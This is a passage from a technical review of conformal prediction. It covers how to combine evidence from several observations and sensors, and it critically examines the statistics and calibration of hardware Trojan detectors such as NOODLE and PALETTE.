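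### Ten artificial classes and 688 species

The first experiment used ten overlapping clusters of points in six dimensions. A small neural network trained on 2,000 points classified 49% of new points correctly. With 1,000 calibration points and α = 0.1, the average prediction set held 6.6 of the ten labels after one observation, and 3.6 after twenty with the distance score. The p-value methods kept coverage above 90%, while majority voting was much too cautious. The binomial shortcut worked for small m but reduced coverage for some of the rarer classes when m was large.

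A set of 3.6 labels is still large for twenty observations. The cluster centres typically lie about 3.5 units apart, and the mean of twenty points has a standard deviation of about 0.4 in each direction, so a good classifier given the mean would rarely confuse two classes. Converting each observation to a p-value first evidently discards much of the information. However, 1,000 calibration points are too few to calibrate a classifier of means, because they make only about five groups of twenty per class, which is not enough to exclude a label at the 10% level.

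The second experiment used the LifeCLEF 2015 collection of 113,205 plant pictures, divided equally into training, calibration and test sets. The classifier was a ResNet50, a standard image network, already trained on Pl@ntNet pictures. It named the right species 43% of the time. A fixed-length list would have needed about 380 species to contain the right one 90% of the time.

Fermanian and colleagues kept only the 688 of 1,000 species that had at least 20 calibration pictures, which left out the hard cases. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) explains that when many species are rare, existing methods produce either small prediction sets that often omit rare species or extremely large ones that cover them.

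For each test case, the experiment drew between one and ten pictures of a species at random. Averaged over species, every method reached the target coverage of 90%, and the p-value methods gave the smallest sets, followed by the votes with binomial or beta-binomial thresholds and then ordinary majority voting. The smallest class had only 14 test pictures, enough for one group of ten, so coverage could not be checked for each species separately.

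### Ties and temperature

With the network's raw outputs, the ordinary vote returned nearly all 688 species. Fermanian and colleagues attribute this to ties between scores. If two raw outputs differ by 40, the softmax gives the weaker label a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The label's score is one minus that probability, which a computer rounds to exactly 1. When more than 5% of a species' calibration pictures score exactly 1, the cutoff for its 95% sets is 1. No score can exceed 1, so every picture's set includes the species. A classifier that is wrong more than half the time could easily produce that many ties.

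One remedy is to divide the raw outputs by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. At a temperature of 20, the gap of 40 shrinks to 2, and the odds between the two labels fall to about 7 to 1. The p-value methods then gave sets of fewer than 100 species even for a single picture.

They also depended less on the temperature, probably because they break ties at random. Each score gets a random number, and equal scores are compared by those numbers. Suppose 20% of a species' calibration pictures score exactly 1. Without random tie-breaking, a picture of a different plant that also scores 1 would have a p-value of 0.2 every time. With it, the p-value is spread between 0 and 0.2, and after a few such pictures the species is excluded from the prediction set. However, the same pictures can give different sets on two runs.

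A higher temperature does not always make prediction sets smaller. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) finds that it typically enlarges them under another common score, which adds up the sorted probabilities until they reach a threshold.

### Photographs that really show one plant

Drawing pictures at random from a species guarantees that the exchangeability assumption holds, but real users photograph one plant. Goëau and colleagues explain that the pictures in each LifeCLEF observation show the same individual plant and were taken by the same person on the same day with the same device. The collection has 41,794 observations, averaging about 2.7 pictures each.

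Fermanian and colleagues repeated the test with these real groups, and the coverage of the p-value methods clearly fell below the target. Majority voting typically kept its coverage but gave larger sets. With ten pictures, the binomial and beta-binomial votes still gave sets about 100 species smaller than the ordinary vote, but without any guarantee. Only 112 groups had ten pictures, so those results are rough. Fermanian and colleagues list the lack of robustness to correlated inputs as a weakness on their conference poster.

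The method fails because a wilted or badly lit plant fits its species poorly in every picture, and each picture is counted as fresh evidence against that species. In the extreme case, a plant's three pictures always have identical p-values. With nine calibration photographs and a nominal error rate of 10%, the distance score would exclude the true species 40% of the time and the sum 20%. The distance score does worse because it also rejects lists of p-values that are bunched together at the high end.

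The choice of which plant part to photograph causes a separate problem. Pl@ntNet ranks flowers as the most informative part and bark as the least. Someone identifying a bare tree in winter may send only bark, whereas 30% of the LifeCLEF pictures show flowers and 12% show stems. The scores for the bark pictures would then be systematically worse than the calibration scores, even if the pictures showed different trees. Calibrating each plant part separately would fix this but leave fewer calibration examples for each part.

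A more realistic assumption is that plants are exchangeable with one another, and so are the photographs of each plant. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) adapts conformal prediction to grouped data, and *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) states the general form of this assumption. But this assumption does not specify how similar two photographs of one plant are, so it does not determine the joint distribution of their p-values, and the simulated cutoffs no longer apply.

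### Why the result does not extend to a camera and a microphone

Gazin and colleagues had batches of different objects in mind, for which exchangeability is natural. It is harder to justify for several photographs of one plant. Their result does not apply to a camera and a microphone recording the same bird, because the camera's score is ranked among camera scores and the microphone's among microphone scores. There is therefore no joint list of 11 scores whose orderings could be equally likely.

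Each modality's p-value can still be valid, but the joint distribution of the p-values depends on whether birds that look unusual also sound unusual. With nine calibration examples per modality, the probability that both p-values take their lowest value, 0.1, can be anything from 0 to 0.1. For two exchangeable photographs it is exactly 1/55. A cutoff that excludes the true species in 3.6% of cases for such photographs would do so in 10% of cases if the image and sound p-values were always equal.

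If both p-values are 0.1 and nothing is known about their dependence, the Bonferroni rule gives 0.2. Recalibrating on nine birds recorded by both devices could lower this to 0.1 at best. The photograph method could still help within one modality, for example by combining several songs recorded by the same microphone, provided these songs differ from each other as much as songs of different birds do. The user would then combine the result with the camera's p-value using a rule that is valid under any dependence.

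## Sensor fusion: combining features, scores or prediction sets

A system can combine the sensors' features, the outputs of separate models or the finished prediction sets instead of merging p-values. Garcia-Ceja (2024) tried all three on the same recordings in *Multi-View Conformal Learning for Heterogeneous Sensor Fusion*.

### Recognising activities from movement and sound

The first dataset, HTAD, covers three volunteers doing seven household activities, such as mopping, sweeping, brushing their teeth and eating chips. A wristband measured acceleration and a phone recorded sound. The dataset has 1,386 three-second windows, each with 16 movement features and 36 sound features. The second dataset, Berkeley MHAD, has 12 people performing 11 actions, such as clapping or sitting down, five times each. Garcia-Ceja used three of its sources: wrist acceleration, four microphones, and a motion-capture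 system that tracks the body's joints (the "skeleton").

The three fused classifiers all use random forests:

- Concatenation puts all the features in one row and trains a single forest on them.
- Stacking trains one forest per sensor and then another forest on their outputs. On HTAD, this last forest receives 19 numbers per window, which encode the activity each sensor predicts and the probability of each activity averaged over the sensors.
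- Intersection calibrates each sensor's forest separately and keeps the labels that appear in every sensor's prediction set.

Concatenation and stacking need only one calibration, after fusion, which keeps the guarantee exact. Each experiment used half the data for training, a quarter for calibration and a quarter for testing, with a permitted error rate of 5%. The table shows averages over 15 random splits.

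| Input or method | HTAD accuracy | HTAD coverage | HTAD labels per set | MHAD accuracy | MHAD coverage | MHAD labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 77.8% | 95.6% | 2.64 | 58.8% | 95.9% | 3.80 |
| Accelerometer | 83.8% | 95.4% | 1.58 | 91.7% | 95.6% | 1.18 |
| Skeleton | – | – | – | 91.5% | 95.2% | 1.18 |
| Concatenation | 88.5% | 95.0% | 1.34 | 96.7% | 94.9% | 0.98 |
| Stacking | 90.7% | 94.9% | 1.17 | 97.5% | 94.3% | 0.95 |
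| Intersection | 90.4% | 94.0% | 1.22 | 96.4% | 96.7% | 1.01 |

All three fused classifiers were more accurate than any single-sensor classifier and gave smaller prediction sets. On HTAD, 15% of the sets from stacking contained more than one activity, compared with 44% for the accelerometer and 82% for sound. Where mopping still shared a set with other activities, sweeping made up 61% of those other labels.

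Concatenation and stacking sometimes fell slightly short of 95% coverage, and Garcia-Ceja suspects this happened because some test samples were unlike the calibration data. Chance is enough to explain the shortfall, since with about 350 calibration windows and 350 test windows, the measured coverage of a single split has a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points. The reported standard deviations on HTAD range from 1.3 to 1.8 points.

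On MHAD, the stacked model's prediction sets contain fewer than one label on average because 4.8% of them are empty. The model's top label is right 97.5% of the time, but at a 5% error level the sets still exclude the true label in about 5% of cases. Most of these errors are harmless, since only about 0.9% of the sets contain a single wrong label. A user who wants fewer empty sets can choose a lower error level, such as 2%.

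The random splits make the results look more general than they are. Neighbouring windows from one person's mopping end up in both the training and test sets, so the measured coverage applies only to new moments of the same people's activities. Data from a fourth volunteer who mops differently would not be exchangeable with data from the first three, so the 95% coverage may not hold for that person.

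### What an intersection guarantees

An intersection misses the true label whenever at least one sensor's set does. With M sensors and an error level of α for each set, the probability of a miss is at most Mα, so coverage can fall to 1 − Mα if the sensors' errors never coincide. Suppose the sound set misses the true label in the noisiest 5% of recordings, the accelerometer set in another 5% where the strap is loose, and the motion-capture set in a further 5% where the person is partly out of view. The intersection of these three 95% sets then has 85% coverage.

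The intersection of the sensors' 95% prediction sets keeps 95% coverage only if the sensors err on the same recordings. Independent errors lower coverage almost as much as errors that never coincide. Combining sensors is most useful when they fail on different recordings, but that is also when a plain intersection loses the most coverage.

Garcia-Ceja calls the intersection model "semi-conformal" for this reason. Yet on MHAD it reached 96.7% coverage, more than any single sensor, which is impossible for a plain intersection. It also produced no empty sets, although some of the accelerometer and skeleton sets were empty, which would make a plain intersection empty too.

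A fallback rule is the likely explanation. When the intersection is empty and the model has to give a single label, it takes the label with the highest average score from the union of the sets. Adding this label to the prediction set in the experiments would explain both oddities. If errors were independent, the intersection alone would have covered about 87% of recordings, so the fallback would have had to restore the right label in about three quarters of the recordings where the intersection excluded it. That is plausible when two of the three sensors are more than 91% accurate.

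The fallback only adds a label, so the guarantee is still 1 − Mα, or 85% for three sensors at α = 0.05. But it hides the empty intersection, which is a useful sign that the sensors conflict.

As with two sets, building each sensor's set at level α/M restores the full guarantee. A label is then in every set exactly when M times its smallest p-value exceeds α, which is the Bonferroni rule. For three sensors and a 5% error rate, each set is built at level 1.67%, so each sensor needs at least 59 calibration examples before it can exclude any label. The MHAD calibration set has about 165 recordings, which is enough. Label-conditional calibration, however, would leave only about 15 recordings per action, too few to exclude a label at 5% even with one sensor.

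### Scores as coordinates

An intersection compares each sensor's score with its own limit, so a label that fits both sensors rather badly can still pass. Ochoa Rivera, Patel and Tewari (2024), in *Conformal Prediction for Ensembles*, instead treat the scores as the coordinates of a point. With an accelerometer and a microphone, each candidate label becomes a point in a plane, and true labels mostly lie near the corner where both scores are 0. An intersection accepts the points in a rectangle at this corner, and a weighted sum of the scores accepts those in a triangle. Their method, conformal score aggregation (CSA), learns the shape from data:

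1. Split the calibration examples into a small part and a large part. Ochoa Rivera and colleagues used 20% and 80%.
2. Draw many random directions, each of which is a set of non-negative weights for the scores.
3. In each direction, compute the weighted sum of the scores for every example in the small part, using its true label, and take a high quantile of these sums as the limit. Use the same quantile level in every direction, and adjust it until a share 1 − α of the examples is within all the limits at once.
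4. For each example in the large part, divide each weighted sum by its limit and record the largest ratio, t.
5. Sort these values of t and take the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where n is the size of the large part. For a new object, keep every label whose t is no larger than this cutoff.

The small part determines the region's shape, and the large part determines its size. A label's t is the factor by which the region must be scaled for its edge to pass through the label's point.

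In an invented example with three directions, the limits are 0.9 for the accelerometer score, 0.9 for the sound score and 1.2 for their sum. "Sweeping" scores 0.8 with both sensors, which gives ratios of 0.89, 0.89 and 1.33, so its t, the largest ratio, is 1.33. "Mopping" scores 0.85 with the accelerometer and 0.10 with sound. Its ratios are 0.94, 0.11 and 0.79, so its t is 0.94. If the cutoff is 1.02, the prediction set contains "mopping" but not "sweeping". Intersecting the two single-sensor sets, each with a limit of 0.9, would keep both.

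CSA is ordinary split conformal prediction with t as a learned score, so it has the usual coverage guarantee. Splitting the calibration data is necessary. When Ochoa Rivera and colleagues used all the calibration examples both to draw the region and to set its size, coverage on five regression datasets was between 86% and 93%, below the 95% target.

The main classification test of CSA combined three neural networks on ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes, at a 10% error level. The individual networks' prediction sets averaged 120 to 137 labels. A majority vote reduced the average to 87, a single weighted sum of the scores to 46, and CSA to 34 with coverage of 90%. All three networks received the same photograph, so the test evaluated an ensemble rather than fusion across modalities.

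The size of the gain is probably due partly to the choice of score, which adds up a network's sorted probabilities down to the candidate label. With 1,000 classes, this sum includes many tiny probabilities that are mostly noise, and combining three networks averages out some of that noise. In regression, CSA's intervals were shorter than the best single model's on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, a simulated robot arm, they were more than twice as long (2.77 against 1.15). Patel, Ochoa Rivera and Tewari (2025) later published the method at NeurIPS in *Conformal Prediction for Ensembles*.

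### Later comparisons of score aggregation

*Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (2026) credits the CSA work with the observation that combining scores keeps more information than combining prediction sets. Several groups have since looked for better ways to combine scores. *Conformity Score Averaging for Classification* (Luo and Zhou, 2025) takes a weighted average of several score functions and uses data splitting to choose the weights while preserving the coverage guarantee. Xu and colleagues object that averaging assumes the scores are on comparable scales, which is often false.

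*Symmetric Aggregation of Conformity Scores for Efficient Uncertainty Sets* (Alami, Zakharia and Ben Taieb, 2026) introduces SACP, a method that puts different models' scores on a common scale without a second calibration split. For each candidate label, SACP turns every score into a conformal e-value by dividing it by its model's average score over the calibration objects and the new object. It then adds the e-values across models and ranks the new object's total among the calibration totals. The guarantee is exact, but the whole calculation has to run again for each label.

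Dividing each model's scores by its average score for true labels also gives more weight to the better model. Suppose true labels average 0.6 with a weak sound model and 0.1 with a strong skeleton model. If a false label scores 0.9 with both, the sound model adds 1.5 to its total and the skeleton model adds 9.

Their comparison used five networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, at a 5% error level:

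| Method | Coverage | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|
| Best single network | 95.1% | 1.53 |
| Majority vote | 98.8% | 2.09 |
| Weighted sum | 94.8% | 1.29 |
| CSA | 95.0% | 1.29 |
| SACP | 95.0% | 1.31 |
| SACP, tuned | 94.9% | 1.28 |

Combining scores was clearly better than picking the best network or voting, but the choice among the four score methods hardly mattered, since their results differed no more than they varied between random splits. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the best single model's prediction sets already averaged 0.96 labels, and no method improved on it noticeably. Even the tuned version of SACP beat the best single model on only five of nine regression datasets.

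The tuned version raises the normalised scores to a power before adding them, and chooses the power that gives the smallest sets on the test objects. This can lower coverage, since the chosen power may give small sets by omitting the true label. Alami and colleagues argue that coverage holds because it holds for every fixed power, but that doesn't guarantee it for a power chosen after seeing the sets. In these tests, coverage was only slightly below the 95% target, at 94.8% to 94.9%, probably because the search adjusts only one number.

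### How much of the gain comes from the second source

A fused system may do better than a single-sensor system because it has had more training. Deng and Wang (2026) examined this in *Fusion Gains Depend on the Implementation and the Calibration Target*, using 18 public regression tasks with two sources each. In ten tasks the sources were naturally distinct, such as two kinds of satellite measurement, or text as one source and audio with video as the other. They fused the sources in four ways: averaging two models' predictions, linear stacking, non-linear stacking, and concatenation. They compared each method with a matched single-source model that went through the same training stages with one source withheld.

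The comparison used the interval score, which penalises both wide intervals and missed values. Linear stacking improved this score by 6.0% over a single-source model without a second training stage, but by 0.1% over a matched single-source model with one, so almost all of the gain came from the extra stage. The four fusion methods agreed on whether fusion helped in only 3 of the 18 tasks. In 12 tasks, including eight of the ten with naturally distinct sources, one method showed a clear gain and another a clear loss.

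The second source still helped on average. When Deng and Wang used separate development data to choose among all the fused and single-source models, the score was about 5 percentage points better than when they chose among only the single-source models. A simpler rule, which chose between one fused model and its matched single-source model, improved the average score by 2.2% to 6.3%. Under one way of calibrating the intervals, however, the rule did worse than the matched single-source model in 4% to 6% of runs. Under another, three of the four fusion methods did worse in 19% to 23% of runs.

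Some of the gain from stacking in Garcia-Ceja's results may come from its final forest, which the single-sensor models lack. Concatenation has no such stage, yet on HTAD it raised accuracy from the accelerometer's 83.8% to 88.5%. Stacking reached 90.7%, so the second sensor probably accounts for most of the improvement there. Deng and Wang kept each day, patient or video within a single part of the data, but the HTAD windows were split at random without that precaution.

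In *Text Image Multimodal Dataset*, Obayemi and Nguyen collected 17,000 pictures of ink cartridges with matching text to classify product listings. Their image-only model had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.59, and their image-and-text model had 0.67. The second model also used a different image network, so the text may not account for all of the improvement.

*Uncertainty Quantification of Multimodal Models* (Obayemi and Nguyen, 2026) calibrates the fused model once, which in principle is the simplest way to get a guarantee. The calibration examples came from the split used to evaluate the model during training, which stopped early when performance no longer improved. If this split decided when to stop, the calibration examples helped choose the model and were no longer exchangeable with new ones.

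The paper concludes that the method consistently achieves the desired coverage, but its tables contradict this. At a permitted error rate of 5%, the 21 rows range from an average prediction set of 30 labels with a 0% error rate to a set of one label with a 97% error rate. Only the first row stays within the 5% limit. At a permitted rate of 10%, only one of 11 rows stays within the limit. The paper does not explain what changes from row to row. A correct calibration would have given a single error rate close to the target, so the results are no evidence that the guarantee holds for this classifier.

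### One calibration or several

Calibrating once after fusion keeps the guarantee exact however the sensors depend on each other, and a model trained on concatenated features can also use interactions between them. For instance, a loud clap with a gentle wrist movement could have normal p-values for sound and movement separately, even if the two rarely occur together.

The cost is that every calibration example needs every modality. If 350 windows have both sound and movement and another 2,000 have only movement, the fused model can use only the 350 for its calibration. Replacing the microphone means recording new paired examples, retraining the fused model and calibrating it again. (A sensor that is absent when the system is in use is a separate problem.)

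A single fused score also doesn't show which sensor has a problem. A score of 0.4 for "clapping" could mean that both sensors fit the label moderately well, or that movement fits perfectly and sound not at all. Separate p-values of 0.60 for movement and 0.01 for sound would show that the sound needs checking.

Merging p-values avoids these problems, because each sensor keeps its own model and calibration set. Xu and colleagues give some idea of what this modularity costs, although their models differed in method and not in modality. They compared ways of merging three regression predictors on public datasets, with a target coverage of 90%:

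| Method | Blog feedback: coverage, length | Concrete strength: coverage, length | Superconductivity: coverage, length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single predictor, chosen on separate data | 92.9%, 23.0 | 90.3%, 21.2 | 90.1%, 47.1 |
| Majority vote of 95% intervals | 97.5%, 48.1 | 97.8%, 29.9 | 97.0%, 60.2 |
| p-values merged by the Cauchy rule | 60.5%, 25.8 | 92.7%, 21.8 | 92.1%, 45.9 |
| COLA, shares of α chosen on separate data | 92.8%, 17.6 | 91.3%, 20.8 | 91.6%, 45.9 |

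The majority vote kept its guarantee but produced much longer intervals. The Cauchy rule, which turns each p-value into a draw from a heavy-tailed distribution and averages the draws, did about as well as the best single predictor on two datasets but covered only 60.5% of true values on the third. COLA, which intersects separately calibrated sets with unequal shares of α, was never worse than the best single predictor and kept its coverage. Merging after calibration therefore need not be inefficient, but COLA needs examples on which all the predictors have been run to choose the shares. Without them, the user has to fix the shares in advance.

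A user with complete calibration examples can get an exact guarantee and still see each sensor's p-value. The fused score determines the prediction set, and the system displays the p-values beside it. Displaying them does not affect coverage as long as nobody changes the set in response. CSA is similar, since a label's individual scores remain visible next to its t.

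## Detecting hardware Trojans from a circuit's graph and its table of features

The chip maker who has to pass a circuit, reject it or send it to an engineer has so far been an invented example. Vishwakarma and Rezaei (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Hardware Trojan Detection Using Multimodal Deep Learning*, built NOODLE, a detector for this task. It computes conformal p-values from a graph of the circuit and from a table of its features, then merges the two p-values for each label.

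### Why Trojans are hard to find and costly to miss

Most hardware Trojans have a trigger, which activates on a rare event, and a payload, which does the damage, such as leaking information or shutting the chip down. *Explainable Hardware Trojan Detection at RTL using Attention Mechanism* (Tian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the trigger of AES-T500, a standard test Trojan hidden in an encryption circuit. This trigger fires only after the circuit has processed four particular 128-bit values in the right order. A random input has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of matching a given value, so ordinary testing will not set it off.

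Many chip companies buy parts of their designs from other firms and pay outside foundries to make the chips. The University of Florida's *Hardware Trojan Detection & Prevention* page describes both practices as openings for an attacker, with consequences ranging from lost profit in consumer electronics to threats to life in military devices. A false alarm takes up an engineer's time, but a missed Trojan can end up in every chip made from the design. Because flaws are hard to patch after fabrication, many detectors examine the source code.

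Attackers don't publish their Trojans, so researchers make their own. Tian and colleagues took 45 infected designs from Trust-Hub, a public collection of test cases: 27 versions of one encryption circuit, 14 of a serial port and 4 of a small processor. They also inserted 18 Trojans into another encryption circuit and collected 147 clean designs from other sources.

Such data can make a detector look better than it is. The clean designs mostly do arithmetic and signal processing, so a classifier that only recognised encryption circuits would already separate many infected designs from clean ones. Tian and colleagues trained a network on the source code, and it found every infected design in each of 20 test rounds while wrongly flagging about 0.6% of the clean ones. The parts of the code that most influenced its answers included trigger logic, which is some evidence that it didn't rely on this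 shortcut. But in one example those parts contained a signal that the makers of the test case had named "Tj_Trig", and a real attacker would choose a less revealing name.

### How NOODLE judges a circuit

NOODLE starts from a circuit's description in Verilog, a language in which engineers specify what a chip does before anyone lays out its transistors. The method has five steps:

1. Convert the source code into a graph and a table. The table contains numbers that describe the code's branches, a natural place to look because Trojans often sit inside conditional statements that seldom run.
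2. Enlarge the data to 500 examples with a generative adversarial network (GAN). This is a pair of networks trained against each other, one producing artificial examples and the other trying to tell them from real ones. Clean and infected circuits go through it separately, so each artificial example inherits a label.
3. Train a convolutional neural network on each modality.
4. For a new circuit, compute label-conditional p-values for "clean" and "infected" from each modality, which makes four p-values.
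5. Merge the two p-values for each label, and keep the label if the result exceeds 1 − E, where E is the confidence level. At 95% confidence the threshold is 0.05.

Vishwakarma and Rezaei also built an early-fusion version, which joins the graph and the table before classification, and they use whichever version scores better.

The paper leaves out two parts of the method. The nonconformity score is a sum of terms from several classifiers, but the paper defines neither the terms nor the classifiers. This affects only the size of the prediction sets, since any fixed score gives valid p-values. The more serious omission is the merging function, which Vishwakarma and Rezaei write only as C(p(1), …, p(N)) without naming it. They cite the comparison of merging rules by Balasubramanian, Chakraborty and Panchanathan and refer readers to a GitHub repository for the code, where anyone reusing the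 method would have to look for the rule.

The choice of combination rule can decide whether an infected circuit goes undetected. Suppose that for such a circuit, the label "infected" has p-values of 0.03 from the graph and 0.20 from the table, and "clean" has 0.40 and 0.15. Fisher's rule combines these into 0.037 for "infected" and 0.23 for "clean", so at the 5% level the prediction set is {clean} and the circuit goes into production. Bonferroni gives 0.06 and 0.30, so both labels stay in the set and an engineer inspects the circuit.

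Fisher's rule also assumes that the p-values are independent, which is hard to defend here because the graph and the table both describe the same source file. A Trojan written to look like ordinary code will probably look ordinary in both, so this case is closer to the three models that read one molecule's features than to a camera and a microphone.

### What the reported scores measure

The main results are Brier scores, which average the squared difference between the predicted probability of a Trojan and the outcome (1 for infected, 0 for clean). A prediction of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the circuit is infected and 0.81 if it is clean, so lower scores are better.

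| Input | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Graph alone | 0.1798 |
| Table alone | 0.1913 |
| Early fusion | 0.1685 |
| Late fusion | 0.1589 |

Both fused versions beat both single modalities, but the test set had only 109 examples. The gap of 0.0096 between late and early fusion adds up to 1.05 over those examples, about the change that would result from one circuit going from confidently right to confidently wrong. The gap between late fusion and the graph alone equals a little over two such changes.

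The scores are also hard to judge because the paper does not give the share of infected circuits. If one test circuit in five were infected, a program that always gave a 20% probability of infection would score 0.16, about the same as late fusion's 0.1589. If half were infected, always answering 50% would score 0.25, and late fusion's score would be a real improvement. Vishwakarma and Rezaei describe their data as highly imbalanced, which suggests that the first case is closer to the truth.

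Late fusion did rank circuits well. The area under its ROC curve was 0.928, so a randomly chosen infected circuit scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one about 93% of the time. With 22 infected circuits among the 109, the standard error would be about 0.04. A good ranking and a mediocre Brier score together suggest that the probabilities are off. Vishwakarma and Rezaei also say the model is not well calibrated, which they attribute to the class imbalance. They add that it is accurate overall but less sensitive, and may be missing infected circuits.

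None of this tests the conformal part. A Brier score is computed from probabilities, but merged p-values for "clean" and "infected" are not probabilities and need not add up to one. Either the scores come from the networks' own probabilities and don't involve the p-values, or they come from p-values converted into probabilities by a method the paper doesn't describe.

NOODLE's results include neither coverage for each class, which would test the guarantee, nor set sizes, which would show how specific the predictions are. With 22 infected circuits in the test set, measured coverage for that class would also have been imprecise, with a standard deviation of nearly 5 percentage points at a 95% target.

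Picking the better version of NOODLE again raises the problem of choosing between two models on calibration data. If the Brier scores came from the test circuits, the selected version's score is also somewhat optimistic.

### Calibrating on generated circuits

The coverage guarantee holds for any classifier, including one trained on circuits generated by a GAN. But calibrating on generated circuits harms coverage, because the guarantee requires calibration and test data to be exchangeable, and generated circuits come from a different source than real Trojans.

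Suppose the nine calibration scores from the first worked example belong to real Trojans: 0.02, 0.04, 0.07, 0.10, 0.16, 0.21, 0.35, 0.48 and 0.72. A GAN then adds 90 artificial Trojans, all scoring below 0.35 because it has learned to produce only typical ones. Without the artificial examples, a new Trojan that scores 0.50 has a p-value of 2/10 = 0.2. With them, its p-value is 2/100 = 0.02, so the set at the 5% level no longer contains "infected". The same happens to every Trojan that scores 0.35 or more, which is about a third of them, so the real error rate on Trojans is near 33% instead of 5%.

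A GAN can also fail in the other direction, by producing artificial Trojans so poor that they fit their own label badly. Their scores are then large, which raises new circuits' p-values for "infected" and keeps that label in nearly every prediction set. The sets become less informative, but the chip maker is not more likely to miss a Trojan.

A calibration set of nine examples can never give a p-value below 0.1. The enlarged set can give lower p-values, but its 90 artificial Trojans are computed from the nine real ones, so they add no evidence about what other Trojans look like.

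NOODLE's calibration set probably contained GAN-generated circuits, since Vishwakarma and Rezaei describe enlarging the data to 500 examples before running the experiment and mention no calibration set reserved for real circuits. If the GAN trained on the data before the split, the training set may also have included near-copies of test circuits, and the 0.928 would then be too high.

The remedy is to split the real circuits first, train the GAN only on the training part, and calibrate and test only on real circuits. This leaves a small calibration set. If half of the 45 infected Trust-Hub designs were used for training and testing, 22 would remain for calibration. The smallest possible p-value would then be 1/23, or 0.043, just low enough for the detector to exclude "infected" at the 5% level. Merging two modalities by Bonferroni would double that to 0.087, so the detector could never declare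 a circuit clean at that level. Calibrating one fused score would avoid this problem. However, 27 of the 45 designs share one base circuit, so the 22 would provide much less information about Trojans in general than 22 unrelated designs would.

### Trojan designers who adapt

An attacker with a copy of the detector, or a similar one, can rewrite a Trojan until the p-value for "infected" drops below α while the one for "clean" stays high. The true label's p-value is then no longer uniform, so the error rate on such Trojans can reach 100% whatever α the user has set. A group at Texas A&M University has released a tool for this kind of search, ATTRITION, which uses reinforcement learning to insert Trojans and evades two classes of detection techniques.

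With label-conditional calibration, an attacker who changes what infected circuits look like can break the coverage guarantee only for that class, because the attacker has no influence on clean circuits. As long as clean circuits keep coming from the same source, the detector excludes "clean" for at most a share α of them, so a set without "clean" is still evidence against a circuit. But a chip maker would release a design when its set excludes "infected", and that exclusion carries no guarantee against an adaptive attacker.

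The detector can also fail on clean designs if the data are put together badly. Suppose all the clean calibration designs do signal processing and all the infected ones are encryption circuits, roughly as in Tian and colleagues' collection. A clean encryption circuit then resembles the infected examples and none of the clean ones, so the detector is likely to flag it as infected.

An extension of conformal prediction handles covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and label does not. It gives more weight to calibration examples of the kinds that have become more common. Reweighting old examples cannot correct for an attacker who puts Trojans into circuits whose features used to indicate a clean circuit, because the attack changes the relation between features and label.

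A second modality would help more against such an attacker if they could not control it directly by editing the source code. *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (2026) uses power traces, which record how much electricity a circuit draws over time. A Trojan that reads like ordinary code might still draw extra power. But measuring a trace requires a finished chip, which is difficult to repair.

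### PALETTE and its simulated evolution

A year before they published NOODLE, Vishwakarma and Rezaei (2023) tried to prepare a detector for Trojans that change. Their detector, PALETTE, introduced in *Risk-Aware and Explainable Framework for Ensuring Guaranteed Coverage*, uses a single modality, the table of branching features. Since nobody has examples of future Trojans, they generated some by training several GANs on resampled copies of the data. They gave each real example a conformal p-value, computed by comparing it with generated ones. They claim this makes the generated Trojans more reliable than those of an ordinary GAN.

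They produced 10,000 artificial examples, kept 20% of them, and worked with three labels:

- "clean" covers real and generated clean circuits;
- "infected" covers only real infected ones;
- "evolved Trojan" covers only generated infected ones.

A random split then gave 1,858 training, 620 calibration and 620 test examples. The calibration set had 470 clean, 33 infected and 117 evolved examples. The scores came from a logistic regression.

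| Error level | Measured error | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.9% | 1.04 |
| 10% | 10.2% | 0.94 |
| 20% | 20.4% | 0.81 |
| 50% | 50.4% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 90.0% | 0.10 |

The measured errors match the targets almost exactly, as the theory predicts for a random split. But the experiment does not test evolution, because the evolved Trojans came from the same generator in all three parts of the data. The classifier had trained on 308 of them and the calibration set contained 117 more, whereas a new Trojan would be in neither. A fairer test would keep the evolved Trojans out of training and calibration, and count how often the sets for them still contain "infected". There is also no reason to think that next year's Trojans will resemble a GAN's variations on this year's, since the GAN has no information about what attackers want.

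One column of the results appears to give the error rate for evolved Trojans alone, 1.2% at the 5% level. The results include no comparable figure for the real infected circuits, which matter more.

PALETTE's formula for p-values divides the count of calibration scores by the number of calibration examples in the class, without the usual added 1. With 33 infected examples, every p-value for "infected" should then be a multiple of 1/33, about 0.03, but the published values include 0.002, 0.053 and 0.078. The software probably broke ties at random, which would produce values between these multiples. If so, the result for one circuit depended partly on chance. Its p-value of 0.053 kept "infected" in the set at the 5% level, but with different random numbers the label would have dropped out 70% of the time.

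Because of the omitted 1, the formula as printed excludes the true label "infected" 5.9% of the time at the 5% level, and 2.9% of the time at the 1% level, when there are 33 calibration examples. The pseudocode under the heading "Mondrian ICP" is worse, because it grows trees on random partitions of the data and computes p-values from the number of trees alone. It uses no calibration examples, so it carries no coverage guarantee. It resembles the Mondrian forest, which is a different method despite the shared name.

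### What happened to the infected circuits

Vishwakarma and Rezaei report an accuracy of 0.85 for logistic regression alone, rising to 0.88 with conformal prediction at the 5% level and 0.90 at the 10% level. The last figure looks like coverage rather than accuracy, since conformal prediction at the 10% level is designed to give 90% coverage.

Vishwakarma (2024), in *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Hardware Trojan Detection*, the master's thesis that combines PALETTE and NOODLE, prints the tables of right and wrong answers behind such accuracies but does not mark which side holds the true labels. In both tables the columns add up to 525, 34 and 61. Two methods tested on the same circuits must agree on the true totals, so the columns are presumably the true numbers of clean, infected and evolved examples. (These totals differ from the thesis's description of the test set, so they probably come from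 another run.)

| | Logistic regression | With conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Clean circuits labelled clean | 462 of 525 | 525 of 525 |
| Real or evolved Trojans labelled clean | 16 of 95 | 68 of 95 |
| Share of all labels correct | 87% | 88% |

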